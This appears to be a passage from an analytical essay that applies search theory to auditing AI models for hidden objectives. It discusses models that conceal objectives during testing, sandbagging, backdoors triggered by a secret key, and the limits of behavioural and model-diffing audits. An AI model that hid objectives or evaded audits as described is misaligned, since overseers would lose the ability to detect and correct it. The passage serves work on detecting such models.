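When cells differ, the auditor needs the corresponding rate for a budget divided among them. In the optimal allocation, every searched cell satisfies

p_i exp(−α_i x_i) = c_i λ/α_i.

The left-hand side is the probability that the target is in cell i and the search misses it. Once the plan includes every cell, adding these probabilities up gives

m = λS, where S = Σ c_i/α_i.

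Since λ is the marginal return, the miss probability m falls at a rate of λ = m/S per unit of budget, so ln m falls by 1/S per unit. Adding one unit of coverage in cell i takes c_i/α_i of budget, and S is the total needed to add one unit in every cell. Dividing the odds by ten takes a budget of 2.3S.

The prior has no effect on this rate, but it does affect where the line starts. Write s_i for cell i's share of S, which is (c_i/α_i)/S. Solving for m gives

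m = exp(−K/S − D), where D = Σ s_i ln(s_i/p_i).

D is the relative entropy of the two sets of shares, a measure of how much they differ. It is zero if the prior masses equal the shares s_i, and positive otherwise. Once every cell is in the plan, an informative prior therefore saves a fixed SD units of budget. In the earlier example with prior masses of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, S is 3 and the saving is 0.72 units. At that stage, an auditor who ignores the prior and divides effort equally needs exactly 0.72 more units to reach the same miss probability.

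In an example from *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, two equally probable cells have rates of 1 and 2, so S = 1 + ½ = 1.5. The miss probability falls as exp(−2K/3), as expected.

Because S sums the effort each cell requires, one difficult cell can dominate it. Suppose nine cells have a detection rate of 1, one has a rate of 0.1, and a unit of search takes one unit of effort in every cell. The nine easy cells contribute 9 to S and the hard one contributes 10, so S is 19 instead of 9. The hard cell raises the effort needed for each factor of ten in confidence from 20.7 to 43.7 units.

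The auditor would not see this at the start. If the ten cells are equally probable, the optimal plan spends none of the first 20.7 units on the hard cell, a threshold that follows from a formula Pierce gives for exponential detection. By then the miss probability has fallen to 19%, and the hard cell accounts for more than half of it. The hard cell then receives 53% of all further effort. Reaching a miss probability of 1% takes 76.7 units in all, compared with 46.1 if all ten cells had a rate of 1.

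A low prior probability for the hard cell delays the slowdown but doesn't prevent it. If that probability is 0.01 and the other cells share the rest equally, the plan starts searching the hard cell after 42.3 units and reaches a miss probability of 1% after 54.5. Each further tenfold reduction in the miss probability again takes 43.7 units.

S can also be used to decide which tools to improve. Doubling the detection rate in the hard cell lowers S from 19 to 14, whereas doubling it in all nine easy cells lowers S only to 14.5.

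In the invented example of an audit across early, middle and late layers, the best methods had rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 per hour, so S is 6.5 hours. Starting from π = 0.1, the ten-hour plan would leave a 2.1% probability that a target exists. Reducing that probability to 0.1% would take about 30 hours in total, and each further tenfold reduction would take about 15 more.

The straight line requires a finite list of cells. In the example of an object lost near a known point, the prior is a normal distribution, which extends without limit, so the search keeps spreading into new areas. The aircraft in that example takes 24 hours to cut the miss probability tenfold, another 45 to do so again and another 65 for the third tenfold cut. An auditor who can always think of another, less likely context that might trigger a behaviour is in a similar position.

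### When the detection rate is uncertain

All these figures assume that the auditor knows the detection rate. Suppose that C is the coverage calculated from an estimated rate, and that the true rate is r times the estimate, where r follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The miss probability is then the average of exp(−rC) over the possible values of r:

m = ∫ exp(−rC) exp(−r) dr = 1/(1 + C).

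At a coverage of C = 4.6, the probability of missing a target that exists is 18%, compared with 1% if the estimated detection rate were known to be right. An auditor who started from π = 0.1 would then put the probability that a target exists at 1.9%, not 0.11%. Lowering that probability to 1% takes a coverage of 10, 0.1% takes 110, and 0.01% takes 1,110. Each further look lowers it by a smaller fraction, because continued failure makes a low detection rate more likely.

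Tatsuno and Kisi (1982), in *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, studied when to give up a random search if both the target's existence and the detection rate are uncertain. The searcher should continue for as long as

probability that the target exists × expected detection rate × value of finding it

exceeds the cost of searching per unit of time. Both the probability and the expected rate fall as the search fails. Their results exclude the exponential distribution of rates used above, because under it the average time needed to find an existing target is infinite. A less spread-out case is a gamma distribution with shape 2 and mean 1, for which m = (1 + C/2)^(−2).

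Suppose that π = 0.1 and finding the target is worth 100 units of effort. A searcher who knows that the rate is 1 stops at C = 2.4, when the probability that a target exists is 1%. A searcher whose rate follows the gamma distribution also stops at C = 2.4, but the probability that a target exists is then 2.2%. In this case, uncertainty about the sensor hardly changes how long it is worth searching, but it more than doubles the probability that a target remains unfound when the search stops.

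Tatsuno and Kisi's remedy was to scatter dummies, objects that look like the target to the sensor, over the search area. The searcher counts how many times dummies turn up to estimate the detection rate. A high count means that the sensor works well, so the searcher can stop sooner. Knowing the detection rate matters most when the searcher wants a lot of confidence. In one of their numerical examples, the target has an even chance of existing. When the search must find 99.9% of the targets that exist, dummies reduce its average length from 13.3 to 4.3 units of time. When it must find only 87% of them, dummies reduce the average from 1.22 to 1.16.

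Planted behaviours can serve the same purpose in an audit. Suppose an auditor begins with the exponential distribution for r, then searches for 20 planted behaviours until all are found, which takes 20 units of coverage in total. The initial estimate was about right, but the miss probability for a real target at C = 4.6 falls from 18% to 1.6%.

That calculation treats r as one unknown number that applies to every target. If some behaviours are inherently harder to find than others, more trials will measure that variation but not reduce it. AuditBench's plain-chat results suggest how much this matters, since success rates in the earlier breakdown ranged from 95% for the most obvious behaviours to about 10% for nine of the 14. If all 14 are equally probable and investigations are independent, ten investigations would miss the target 22% of the time. Using only the average success rate of 35.5%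 would give 1.2%. Starting from π = 0.1, ten investigations that find nothing would lower the probability that a target exists to 2.4% with the varying rates and 0.14% with the average rate.

An unknown detection probability also limits audits that do find failures. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) considers audits that add newly uncovered failures to those already known. If the auditor knows the probability of uncovering a failure, dividing the number found by that probability corrects the estimate. Otherwise, the audit gives only an upper limit on how aligned the system is. When an audit finds nothing, the corrected number is still zero, so the auditor needs π and m. The paper adds that if audits get worse at detection as systems grow, measured alignment could stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero.

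### Targets that no method can find

A cell that none of the auditor's methods can search has a detection rate of zero, which makes c_i/α_i and therefore S infinite. If such cells hold a fraction u of the prior mass, m can never fall below u, and the probability that a target exists can never fall below

πu/(1 − π + πu).

With π = 0.1 and u = 0.2, this limit is 2.2%. A coverage of 3 over the detectable cells already brings the probability down to 2.6%, and unlimited searching with the same methods would lower it by only another 0.4 percentage points. A new method that could eventually find half of the currently undetectable targets would lower the limit to 1.1%.

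The table compares what an auditor who starts from π = 0.1 needs in each case. The last column gives the limit on u, which applies no matter how long the search runs.

| Probability to reach | Coverage, known rate | Coverage, exponentially distributed rate | Undetectable prior mass must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 4.7 | 110 | 0.90% |
| 0.01% | 7.0 | 1,110 | 0.09% |

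Trials with planted behaviours provide some evidence about u, but they need many different kinds of behaviour. Suppose a method eventually found all 14 behaviours in AuditBench, and the auditor had originally considered every value of u equally likely. The expected value of u would then be 1/16, or 6.3%, and the probability could fall no lower than 0.7%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the method would have to find all of 109 kinds of planted behaviour. These figures also assume that a real hidden objective resembles the planted ones, as if it were drawn from the same collection.

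### Can behavioural tests be evidence of absence?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests, however well designed, cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective. Their main reason is that a model hiding a property during testing leaves the same behavioural record as one that never had it. They also contend that AI laws and guidelines increasingly presume evidence that hidden objectives are absent.

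In Bayesian terms, m = 1 for a model that hides its objective in every test. Both hypotheses then predict the same result, so passing the tests does not change the odds. But this holds only for models that hide perfectly. Suppose they make up a fraction h of the prior probability of a hidden objective, and that thorough testing would expose all the others. Passing the tests then multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by h. Starting from 10%, the probability falls to 2.2% if h is 0.2, but only to 9.1% if h is 0.9. The argument therefore limits how strong evidence of absence can be without ruling it out, and the disagreement is about the size of h.

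The existing trials give a mixed picture of h. AuditBench's agent succeeded in about a third of investigations through chat alone, so the models it investigated did not leave the same record as a model without the behaviour. But those models were trained to deny the behaviour when asked, not to suppress it whenever they suspected a test. The UK AI Security Institute's trial on sandbagging is closer to what Seth and Sankarapu have in mind, because its models performed badly on purpose during testing. The auditors in that trial initially missed one of the two sandbaggers.

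Seth and Sankarapu consider the objection that tests can at least provide probabilistic bounds, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. They answer that those products' failure modes are comparatively well understood, and that physics or chemistry limits their operating conditions. They argue that nothing comparable exists yet for advanced AI, so the bounds would apply only to the model's outputs in the test environment. Auditors would therefore not know the prior masses or detection rates that the calculation needs. This is the stronger part of their case. To get from 10% to 0.01%, an auditor has to believe that h is below 0.09%, and the published trials are far too small to support that.

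The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than in principle. A Bayesian can accept that no current behavioural test justifies near-certainty that a hidden objective is absent, and still hold that a good test justifies lowering the probability of one from 10% to a few per cent. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or robustness to specified inputs. They also write that they would substantially revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without examining the model's internals. That concession fits the Bayesian account better than their own, because it makes the value of a test that finds nothing depend on how often such tests detect hidden objectives when they are present.

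Srivastava gives the objection a mathematical form. A model behaves like a safe one except on certain trigger inputs, which have probability ε in testing and a higher probability δ in deployment. Let L be the difference in expected harm between trigger inputs and others, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, any estimate of the deployment risk from n random test inputs has an expected error of at least

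(δL/4)(1 − ε)^n.

When the coverage nε is at most 1/6, the error is at least (5/24)δL. At a coverage of 1/6, the tests have only about a 15% chance of including a trigger, so this result describes an audit that has barely begun. As testing continues, the lower limit on the error shrinks at the rate given by the random-search law. In practice, though, an auditor who does not know ε cannot tell how far along the audit is.

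Srivastava also shows that choosing inputs adaptively does not help against a trigger set that is effectively random, since each new input still has probability ε of being a trigger. A further result, which relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, describes a model whose unsafe behaviour the deployment environment can always activate with a secret key, while no evaluator with feasible computing power and without the key can tell the model from a safe one. Cells with a detection rate of practically zero can therefore exist for behavioural tests. The result does not establish how much prior mass these cells should get, which is probably more if the concern is deliberate sabotage than if it is an accident of training.

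Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model, including probes, experiments that alter activations, and comparisons of the model before and after training. The same formula applies, because internal methods can miss targets too. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. If a probe also caught 95% of the objectives that behavioural tests could never reveal, the 2.2% limit for h = 0.2 would fall to 0.11%. However, the study tested probes on deceptive responses rather than hidden objectives, and such a probe would have nothing to detect in a model that was not deceiving anyone during the test.

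## Targets that move, and audits repeated during training

All of these calculations assume that the target stays in one cell, but submarines move, and a model keeps changing for as long as its developer trains it. If the target moves, an old miss becomes weaker evidence about where it is now. Suppose a searcher has searched cell A so thoroughly that any target must be in cell B, and a target switches cells with probability 0.1 each hour. After three hours the probability that it is in A is back up to 24%, and after ten hours it is 45%. A plan for a fixed target would still treat A as nearly empty.

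Earlier searches that found nothing are still evidence about whether a target exists, because even if the target has since moved, those searches must still have missed it. They lose that value only if a new target can appear, which can happen between two versions of a model.

### Planning for the looks still to come

For a fixed target with exponential detection, always putting the next bit of effort where it most increases the chance of detection is optimal throughout the search. Washburn (1980), in *On a search for a moving target*, called this strategy "myopic" and gave an example in which it is not optimal against a moving target. If some of the target's possible paths lead to places where the searcher will easily find it later, effort may be better used now on the other paths.

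Scott Brown, an analyst at Wagner Associates, found a way to account for later looks. According to Samuelson, his paper was at a journal for more than two years without a response from the referees. It appeared in 1980 as *Optimal Search for a Moving Target in Discrete Time and Space*.

Divide the search into periods t = 1 to T, each with its own budget K_t, and let q_ij be the probability that a target in cell i is in cell j in the next period. Brown's method uses two weights for every cell and period:

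- F_it, the forward weight, is the probability that the target is in cell i in period t and that all earlier search has missed it.
- B_it, the backward weight, is the probability that a target in cell i in period t escapes all later search.

The forward weights start from the prior masses, and the backward weights start from 1 in the last period. The others follow from

F_j,t+1 = Σ_i F_it exp(−α_i x_it) q_ij,

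B_it = Σ_j q_ij exp(−α_j x_j,t+1) B_j,t+1.

For any period t, the miss probability of the whole search is then

m = Σ_i F_it exp(−α_i x_it) B_it.

This is the formula for a fixed target, with F_it B_it in place of p_i. If the effort in some period is not the best fixed-target allocation for these weights, replacing it with the best one lowers m. An optimal plan must therefore use the best fixed-target allocation in every period. Brown showed that, conversely, any plan that does this is optimal. This is because m is a convex function of all the efforts together, so a plan that no small change can improve is the best overall.

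The algorithm applies the test repeatedly:

1. Set every B_it to 1 and go forward through the periods, solving the fixed-target problem in each. This gives the myopic plan.
2. Go backward from the last period and calculate the B_it for the current plan.
3. Go forward again. In each period, solve the fixed-target problem with weights F_it B_it, replace the old allocation, and update the next period's forward weights.
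4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the plan stops changing.

Each replacement is the best choice for its period given the rest of the plan, so none can lower the detection probability. *The Optimal Search Plan for a Moving Target Minimizing the Expected Risk* (Iida and Hozaki, 1988) notes that Iida had already used essentially the same procedure to calculate a numerical example.

### Two cells over two hours

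A target is in cell A with probability 0.6 and in cell B with probability 0.4. If it is in A, it stays there. If it is in B, it moves to A with probability 0.5 after the first hour. The searcher has one unit of effort in each hour, and the detection rate is 1 in both cells.

In the first pass, the fixed-target formula assigns 0.70 of the first hour's effort to A and 0.30 to B. If the search fails, the target is equally likely to be in either cell, with a weight of 0.297 in each. Half of B's weight then moves to A, leaving 0.446 in A and 0.149 in B. This difference is large enough that the searcher spends the whole second hour in A.

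The second pass starts with the backward weights. A target in A during the first hour will still be there in the second, so it escapes with probability exp(−1) = 0.37. A target in B has an even chance of staying there, where nobody will look, so it escapes with probability ½(0.37 + 1) = 0.68. The weights for the first hour become 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.22 for A and 0.4 × 0.68 = 0.27 for B. The searcher should now favour B in the first hour, although the target is more likely to be in A. The second hour's effort stays in A, so the backward weights don't change and the plan has converged.

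| Plan | Hour 1, A and B | Hour 2, A and B | Found in hour 1 | Found by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores movement | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.50 | 40.6% | 64.0% |
| First pass (myopic) | 0.70, 0.30 | 1, 0 | 40.6% | 68.7% |
| Second pass (optimal) | 0.39, 0.61 | 1, 0 | 37.7% | 70.2% |

A searcher who might have to stop after an hour should prefer the myopic plan. No plan is best at both times, so this search has no uniformly optimal plan.

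### When to stop improving a plan

Larger problems need more passes, and a planner wants to know how much another could gain. Washburn (1978), in *Search for a Moving Target*, derived an upper limit from the marginal returns, which for exponential detection are

D_it = α_i F_it exp(−α_i x_it) B_it.

Returns diminish, so switching to another plan can't gain more than the current marginal returns predict. In each period, the most favourable switch would move the whole budget from the searched cell with the lowest return to the cell with the highest. The best possible detection probability is therefore at most

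P + Σ_t K_t (highest D_it − lowest D_it among searched cells).

After the first pass in the example, the returns in the first hour are 0.109 in A and 0.203 in B. In the second hour, the only searched cell already has the highest return. The optimum is therefore at most 68.7% + 9.4% = 78.1%, well above its true value of 70.2%. After the second pass, both returns in the first hour are 0.149 and the upper limit equals the plan's value, which proves that the plan is optimal.

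In Washburn's own example, a searcher had 80 looks at a target wandering along a row of 67 cells. The first pass gave a detection probability of 70.54%, which further passes could raise by at most 3.93 percentage points. By the fifth pass, the probability was 70.92% and the most it could still rise was 0.36 points, so the extra passes mainly tightened the limit on further gain. In his 1983 paper *Search for a Moving Target*, Washburn extended the method to other objectives and named it the forward-and-backward algorithm.

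The product F_it B_it depends on two assumptions. Misses in different periods must be independent, as they are with exponential detection, and the target's next move must depend only on its present cell. Stone found conditions that need neither. Let Z be the total effective effort that the target meets along its path, and b(Z) the resulting detection probability. The marginal return in cell i at time t is then

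α_i × Pr(target in i at t) × E[b′(Z) | target in i at t].

In an optimal plan, this return has the same value λ_t in every cell searched at time t and is no higher in any other cell. If b is concave, any plan that meets this condition and spends the whole budget is optimal. According to Iida and Hozaki, the result places practically no restrictions on how the target moves. A searcher who can also shift budget between periods should equalise λ_t across the periods that get any effort.

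### How much foresight is worth

In many searches, looking ahead makes little difference. In *Numerical Optimization of Search for a Moving Target* (1978), Stone, Brown, Buemi and Hopkins calculated plans for finding a submarine that leaves a small square and reaches a similar one 60 miles south eight hours later. The myopic plan had a 35.7% chance of finding the submarine within one hour and a 92.6% chance within eight. The plan that was optimal for eight hours had chances of 31.1% and 93.2%. In the first hour, the eight-hour plan put most of its effort around the edges of the square and less than a fifth as much effort into the central cell as the myopic plan did.

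Optimal plans also depend on when the search will end, so a searcher can't extend the best four-hour plan into the best eight-hour one. Brown and colleagues therefore recommended using myopic plans in operations when they are close to optimal. A simpler plan that covered one rectangle evenly each hour still reached 92.2%.

Planning ahead helped more when the target could choose between very different routes. In one example, the submarine could pass an obstruction on either side, and planning ahead raised the detection probability from 46.5% to 51.9%. In another, where detection was also easier in some regions than in others, it rose from 48% to 58%. Stone told Samuelson that a Navy planning system based on a variation of Brown's method roughly doubled the detection probability of aircraft searches compared with manual planning, though that comparison measures the effect of the whole system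 rather than of planning ahead alone.

All these methods assume that the searcher can divide effort as finely as needed and search anywhere in the next period. A ship can't do this, and planning its route is a much harder problem.

The best search plan sometimes includes a pause. In Iida and Hozaki's example, a target moves along five cells. At each step it stays or moves one cell to the right with equal probability, until it reaches the fifth cell and remains there. The searcher pays for effort and earns a fixed reward for finding the target within ten periods. The optimal plan makes a small search of the first cell, where a target might not reach the fifth cell in time, and then does nothing for three periods. It then searches the fifth cell with increasing effort and adds neighbouring cells near the end. With only three periods, the optimal plan uses the full budget throughout. Waiting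 helps in this example because the target becomes easier to locate and the reward does not shrink with delay.

### When a target can appear between audits

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which auditors can examine separately. A hidden objective might be absent from early checkpoints and appear later. It might also change form, for instance from something the model openly states to something it conceals, which in search terms is a move to another cell. Further training might also remove it.

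The possibility of a new target limits how much confidence repeated audits can justify. Let h be the probability that a target arises between one audit and the next if there was none before, and suppose that a target remains once it has arisen. Each audit misses an existing target with probability m, independently of the others. If the odds of presence after one clean audit are o, further training raises them to (o + h)/(1 − h). The next clean audit multiplies this by m, as in the posterior formula for a single search, so

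new odds = m(o + h)/(1 − h).

The odds stop falling when the new odds equal the old ones, which happens at o = hm/(1 − h − m). As a probability, this is

hm/((1 − h)(1 − m)), or approximately hm/(1 − m) when h is small.

For h = 0.01 and m = 0.3, the probability that a target exists settles at 0.43%. The table compares repeated audits of a finished model with audits of successive checkpoints, starting from π = 0.1.

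| Clean audits | Finished model | Model still in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.30% | 0.73% |
| 5 | 0.027% | 0.46% |

After three or four audits, the earlier history hardly matters. The floor depends on the quality of each audit and on how much can change between audits. Lowering m to 10% lowers the floor to 0.11%. If m were 64.5%, the average for AuditBench's agent using only chat, the floor would be 1.8%.

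The value of h is harder to estimate than m, because trials with planted behaviours don't show how often such behaviours arise on their own. It is also doubtful that the audits are independent. Suppose that one in ten of the targets that arise is one that the auditor's methods can never find. These targets accumulate, so the probability that a target exists no longer levels off at a low value. With h = 0.01 and m = 0.3 for the rest, it is 6.5% after 50 clean audits and still rising.

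If training can also remove a target, the floor is lower. With a 50% chance of removal between audits, it is about 0.35% instead of 0.43%.

### Many light audits or one heavy one

An auditor with a fixed budget could spread it over the checkpoints or save it for the final model. If only the final model matters and detection is equally easy throughout training, saving it is better. Early audits cannot find a target that arises later, whereas a final audit applies the whole budget to every target that has arisen.

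Suppose there are ten checkpoints, no target at the start, a 1% chance of one arising before each checkpoint, and enough budget for a total coverage of 3. If a single audit at the last checkpoint finds nothing, the probability that the model has a target is 0.52%. If the budget is instead split equally among ten audits, one at each checkpoint, and they all find nothing, the probability is 2.7%. If the detection rate is uncertain and follows the exponential distribution used earlier, the probabilities are 2.6% for the single audit and 4.3% for the ten audits, so the single audit is still better, but by less.

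The comparison changes if a target can do harm during training, for instance because the developer already uses the checkpoints for its own work. With h = 0.01 and m = 0.3, the probability that a target is present rises from 0.43% just after an audit to about 1.4% just before the next, and averages roughly 0.9%. Combining every two audits into one twice as thorough lowers the probability just after an audit to 0.2%, which gives more assurance at a chosen moment. But the probability then rises to about 2.2% before the next audit and averages 1.2%, so frequent light audits keep the average risk lower.

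Early audits are also worthwhile if targets become harder to find. Suppose that half the targets arise early and have a detection rate of 1 per unit of effort at that stage, but the model later learns to hide them and the rate falls to 0.1. The other half arise late and have a rate of 1 at the end. Spending three units of effort on the final model alone misses the target 40% of the time. The best plan spends 1.4 units early and 1.6 at the end, and misses it 21% of the time. By Brown's reasoning, the early audit should concentrate on behaviours that a later audit would probably miss, even if others are more likely at that stage.

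Developers already direct some search effort at models in training, as OpenAI does with its monitoring. To calculate a floor from such a programme, an outsider would need to know how much training takes place between audits and how often each audit would miss a planted behaviour. Anthropic's count of audit sessions per model doesn't provide either figure.

### Comparing one version with another

Comparing a checkpoint with an earlier version could narrow the search. Model diffing methods look for systematic differences between two models.

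*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that needs no text related to the hidden behaviour. It runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averages the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. The researchers translated these averages into related words and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to steer its output. A model trained on false facts about baking cakes, when steered this way, produced text about baking in response to a request for a joke.

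They gave this evidence to an auditing agent and tested it on 33 models, most of which had been trained to believe false facts. With five further questions to the models, the agent identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of them, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 questions but no activation differences. This standard was lenient, since naming the topic of the false facts was enough. The agent with activation differences gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30% of the models, and the other agent did so for 1%.

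These results probably overstate what the method would find between two checkpoints of an ordinary training run. The traces seem to come from overfitting to a narrow set of examples that share a theme. The kind of broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left few or no traces, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow training mostly removed them. An objective that emerged gradually from varied training might therefore leave nothing this method could detect.

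AuditBench is a harder test because its models were trained not to confess. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tried two methods on it. One subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the strongest direction of change in each matrix of differences. On models trained on invented documents, it did substantially better than the best earlier methods, but on models trained on chat transcripts it stayed close to the baseline. AuditBench's other tools showed the same divide, so part of the success may again come from how the researchers planted the behaviour. The other method compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word and amplifies the differences, which can reveal words that the fine-tuned model would almost never produce. It performed about as well, and it also worked when a version prompted to behave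 safely replaced the original model in the comparison.

An auditor may not need access to a model's weights or activations. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to pairs of models. In the simple method, a language model described how each pair of replies differed, and a program grouped the descriptions into recurring patterns. The other method passed the replies through a sparse autoencoder to find features that were active more often for one model. The two methods predicted differences in new replies about equally well. The simple method's descriptions were usually more general, while the autoencoder method often pointed to particular words or symbols.

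Both methods detected a model that researchers had trained to give risky financial advice, although harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of the test cases. Neither detected that another model assumed its user was female, because the model never stated that assumption in its replies to those prompts. They showed only that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, a side effect of the training. Kempf and colleagues also compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes in style, including a rise in the share of replies with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. They do not think these methods have been tested well enough to serve as an audit by themselves.

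It also matters which earlier version each checkpoint is compared with. Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it gives just one chance to find a new target, because a target missed the first time is present in both models at the next comparison. With h = 0.01 and a 30% chance of missing a new target, 50 clean comparisons would leave a 16% probability that one exists, compared with 0.43% for audits that examine each checkpoint afresh. Comparing every checkpoint with the same early version avoids this problem, provided the difference can still be interpreted as other changes accumulate. The study of narrow fine-tuning gives some evidence that it can. Its agent did about as well when the comparison was with the model before chat training, even though the difference then included everything chat training had changed.

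## False targets and misleading findings

Comparing two versions of a model turns up many differences unrelated to a hidden objective, and someone has to investigate each suspicious one before dismissing it. In search theory, a contact is a signal that might come from the target, and a false target is something else that produces similar contacts. *Search Procedures in the Presence of False Contacts* (Dobbie, 1974) lists examples for a sonar search: wrecks, sea mounts, whales, and decoys such as clouds of bubbles from chemicals that the submarine expels. Equipment noise also produces contacts, without any object causing them. Morse adds that a searcher can mark a wreck on the chart and ignore it afterward, but has to check a whale again at every contact.

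An audit has equivalents of all three. A harmless habit of the model is like a wreck once someone has described it. One that takes a new form each time is more like a whale, and a random misjudgement by the language model that scores the transcripts is noise.

### The price of false contacts

If false contacts arise at a rate of δ per unit of search effort and each takes τ units to resolve, each unit of search requires 1 + δτ units of effort in total. With δ = 5 and τ = 0.4, the total is 3, so false contacts triple the effort required. The allocation rule for cells that require different amounts of effort per unit of search still applies, with c_i = 1 + δ_iτ_i.

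Suppose the target is in a cluttered cell with probability 0.6 or a clean one with probability 0.4. A unit of coverage takes 3 units of effort in the cluttered cell and 1 in the clean one, and both detection rates are 1. The initial return per unit of effort is 0.6/3 = 0.2 in the cluttered cell and 0.4 in the clean one, so the search starts in the clean cell, even though the target is less likely to be there. With one unit of effort in total, the best plan spends 0.77 on the clean cell and 0.23 on the cluttered one, and finds the target 25.9% of the time. A planner who ignored the false contacts would spend 0.70 on the cluttered cell and succeed 22.8% of the time. In a very long search, however, the cluttered cell takes about three quarters of the effort, because each unit of coverage there takes three times as much.

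Kress, Lin and Szechtman (2008), in *Optimal discrete search with imperfect specificity*, proved a similar rule for separate looks. In their example, a hostage is in one of several city blocks. A sensor takes time c_i to scan block i, and signals a detection with probability a_i if the hostage is there and q_i if not. After a false signal, a ground team spends time V_i searching the whole block and rules it out for good. To minimise the expected time, the searcher always scans the block with the highest value of

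p_i a_i/(c_i + q_i V_i).

The proof swaps adjacent looks, as it does without false alarms. Suppose each scan takes one hour and a ground search takes ten. Block A has p = 0.5, a = 0.8 and q = 0.3, which gives an index of 0.4/4 = 0.10. Block B has p = 0.3, a = 0.6 and q = 0.05, which gives 0.18/1.5 = 0.12, so scanning starts in B. If the sensor could keep scanning while the ground team worked, V_i would drop out of the index and scanning would start in A.

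### What the searcher knows about the clutter

The total time per unit of search stays at 1 + δτ only if false contacts keep coming at the same rate. Dobbie calls the work of Stone and J. A. Stanshine the first serious attempt at a theory of search with false targets. In their model, the rate changes because false targets are real, stationary objects that the searcher marks after identifying them and never has to investigate again. Their other assumptions imply that the number of false targets follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if the objects were scattered independently over the area.

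McCray (2017), in *Optimal Semi-Adaptive Search with False Targets*, gives the allocation formula that Stone and Stanshine published with C. A. Persinger in 1972. If the searcher resolves every contact, the formula sets the marginal return in cell i at

p_i b_i′(x_i)/(1 + N_i τ b_i′(x_i)),

where N_i is the expected number of false targets in the cell and b_i′ is the slope of the detection function, which is the same for true and false targets. With N = 5, τ = 0.4 and a detection rate of 1, the price of searching starts at 3 and falls to 1.27 after two units of search. Those two units take 3.7 units of budget, compared with 6 if the searcher could not mark what had already turned up.

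Dobbie allowed the number of false targets to follow any distribution. He pointed out that finding a false target leaves the distribution of the remaining number unchanged only when the distribution is Poisson. The table shows the expected number of false targets remaining after a search that finds each one with probability one half, if the searcher expected five at the start. In the last column, the density of false targets is unknown and follows an exponential distribution.

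| False targets found | Exactly five exist | Poisson number | Unknown density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.3 |

The last column is probably closest to an audit, since a network that has already produced five harmless oddities is likely to have more. An auditor should then move on from that cell sooner than would be optimal under the Poisson model.

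The best plan therefore depends in general on how many false targets the searcher has found, as *Some Search Problems with False Contacts* (Dobbie, 1973) had shown. Morse describes Dobbie's example of two equal areas with a single false target, known to be in area 1. If the detection rate is 1 and an investigation takes one unit of effort, searching area 1 at first takes twice as much effort as searching area 2. Comparing initial returns suggests starting in area 1 only if the probability that it contains the target is above 0.667. Dobbie's exact threshold is lower, at 0.642, because a searcher who finds the false target early can search the rest of area 1 without spending more effort on false targets.

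McCray knew of no other plan of this kind that had been solved. Such plans are hard to solve because the searcher has to prepare for every possible history of contacts. A practical alternative is to recalculate the plan at intervals. McCray reports that in Stone's simulations this shortened the average search by up to 30%, with the largest gains when false targets were few and took a long time to investigate.

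The positions of false targets can also help a searcher locate the real one. In McCray's simulations, a searcher looks for an airliner's flight recorder on a seabed scattered with rocks and pieces of the wreck. A fixed plan succeeded in 51% of searches, and recalculating the plan raised the success rate to 68%. Using the positions of the false targets to estimate where the wreckage was concentrated raised it to 80%. This last gain depends on the recorder lying among the wreckage. Similarly, the training that gives a network a hidden objective may have side effects that could help an auditor find the objective, but only if the auditor can tell them from unrelated quirks.

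### When to finish an investigation

Under Stone and Stanshine's assumptions, the searcher should investigate every contact at once and continue without interruption until it is clear what it is. According to McCray, this result applies when a real target takes at least as long to identify as a false one. The general condition is that the expected time spent on a false target, per unit of probability of identifying a real one, never rises as the investigation continues. (McCray writes this condition the wrong way round in one place, but explains it correctly.)

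Identification times affect whether a searcher should keep investigating a contact. In one example, a contact has a 20% chance of being real, and identification times are exponentially distributed. If a real target takes four hours on average to identify and a false one takes one hour, a contact still unresolved after two hours has a 53% chance of being real, so the searcher should carry on. If the averages are reversed, the chance falls to 5%, and the time is probably better spent elsewhere. In that case, Stone and his colleagues recommend dividing effort between new search and unfinished investigations.

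A contact caused by noise is harder to dismiss because there is no object to identify. In *Optimal Investigating Search Maximizing the Detection Probability*, Iida, Hohzaki and Kaiho (1997) assumed that such contacts arrive at random throughout the search and that no investigation can prove them false, so the searcher needs a time limit for each investigation. In one of their examples, half the contacts are real, a new contact arrives every five units of time on average, and confirming a real one takes one unit on average. With less than 3.85 units left in the search, the searcher should spend all of it on the current contact. With much more time left, their equations imply that the searcher should give up after about 2.6 units, when the probability that the contact is real has fallen from 50% to 7%.

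Komiya, Iida and Hohzaki (2006), in *An Optimal Investivation in Two Stage Search with Recognition Errors*, modeled a search with both noise and false targets that are real objects, and allowed the searcher to misjudge either. In their numerical examples, the searcher is wrong 40% of the time, and mistaking a false target for the true one wastes an average of 60 out of 160 units of time. An investigation is worth starting only if the chance of confirming the true target outweighs both the lost search time and the risk of pursuing a false target.

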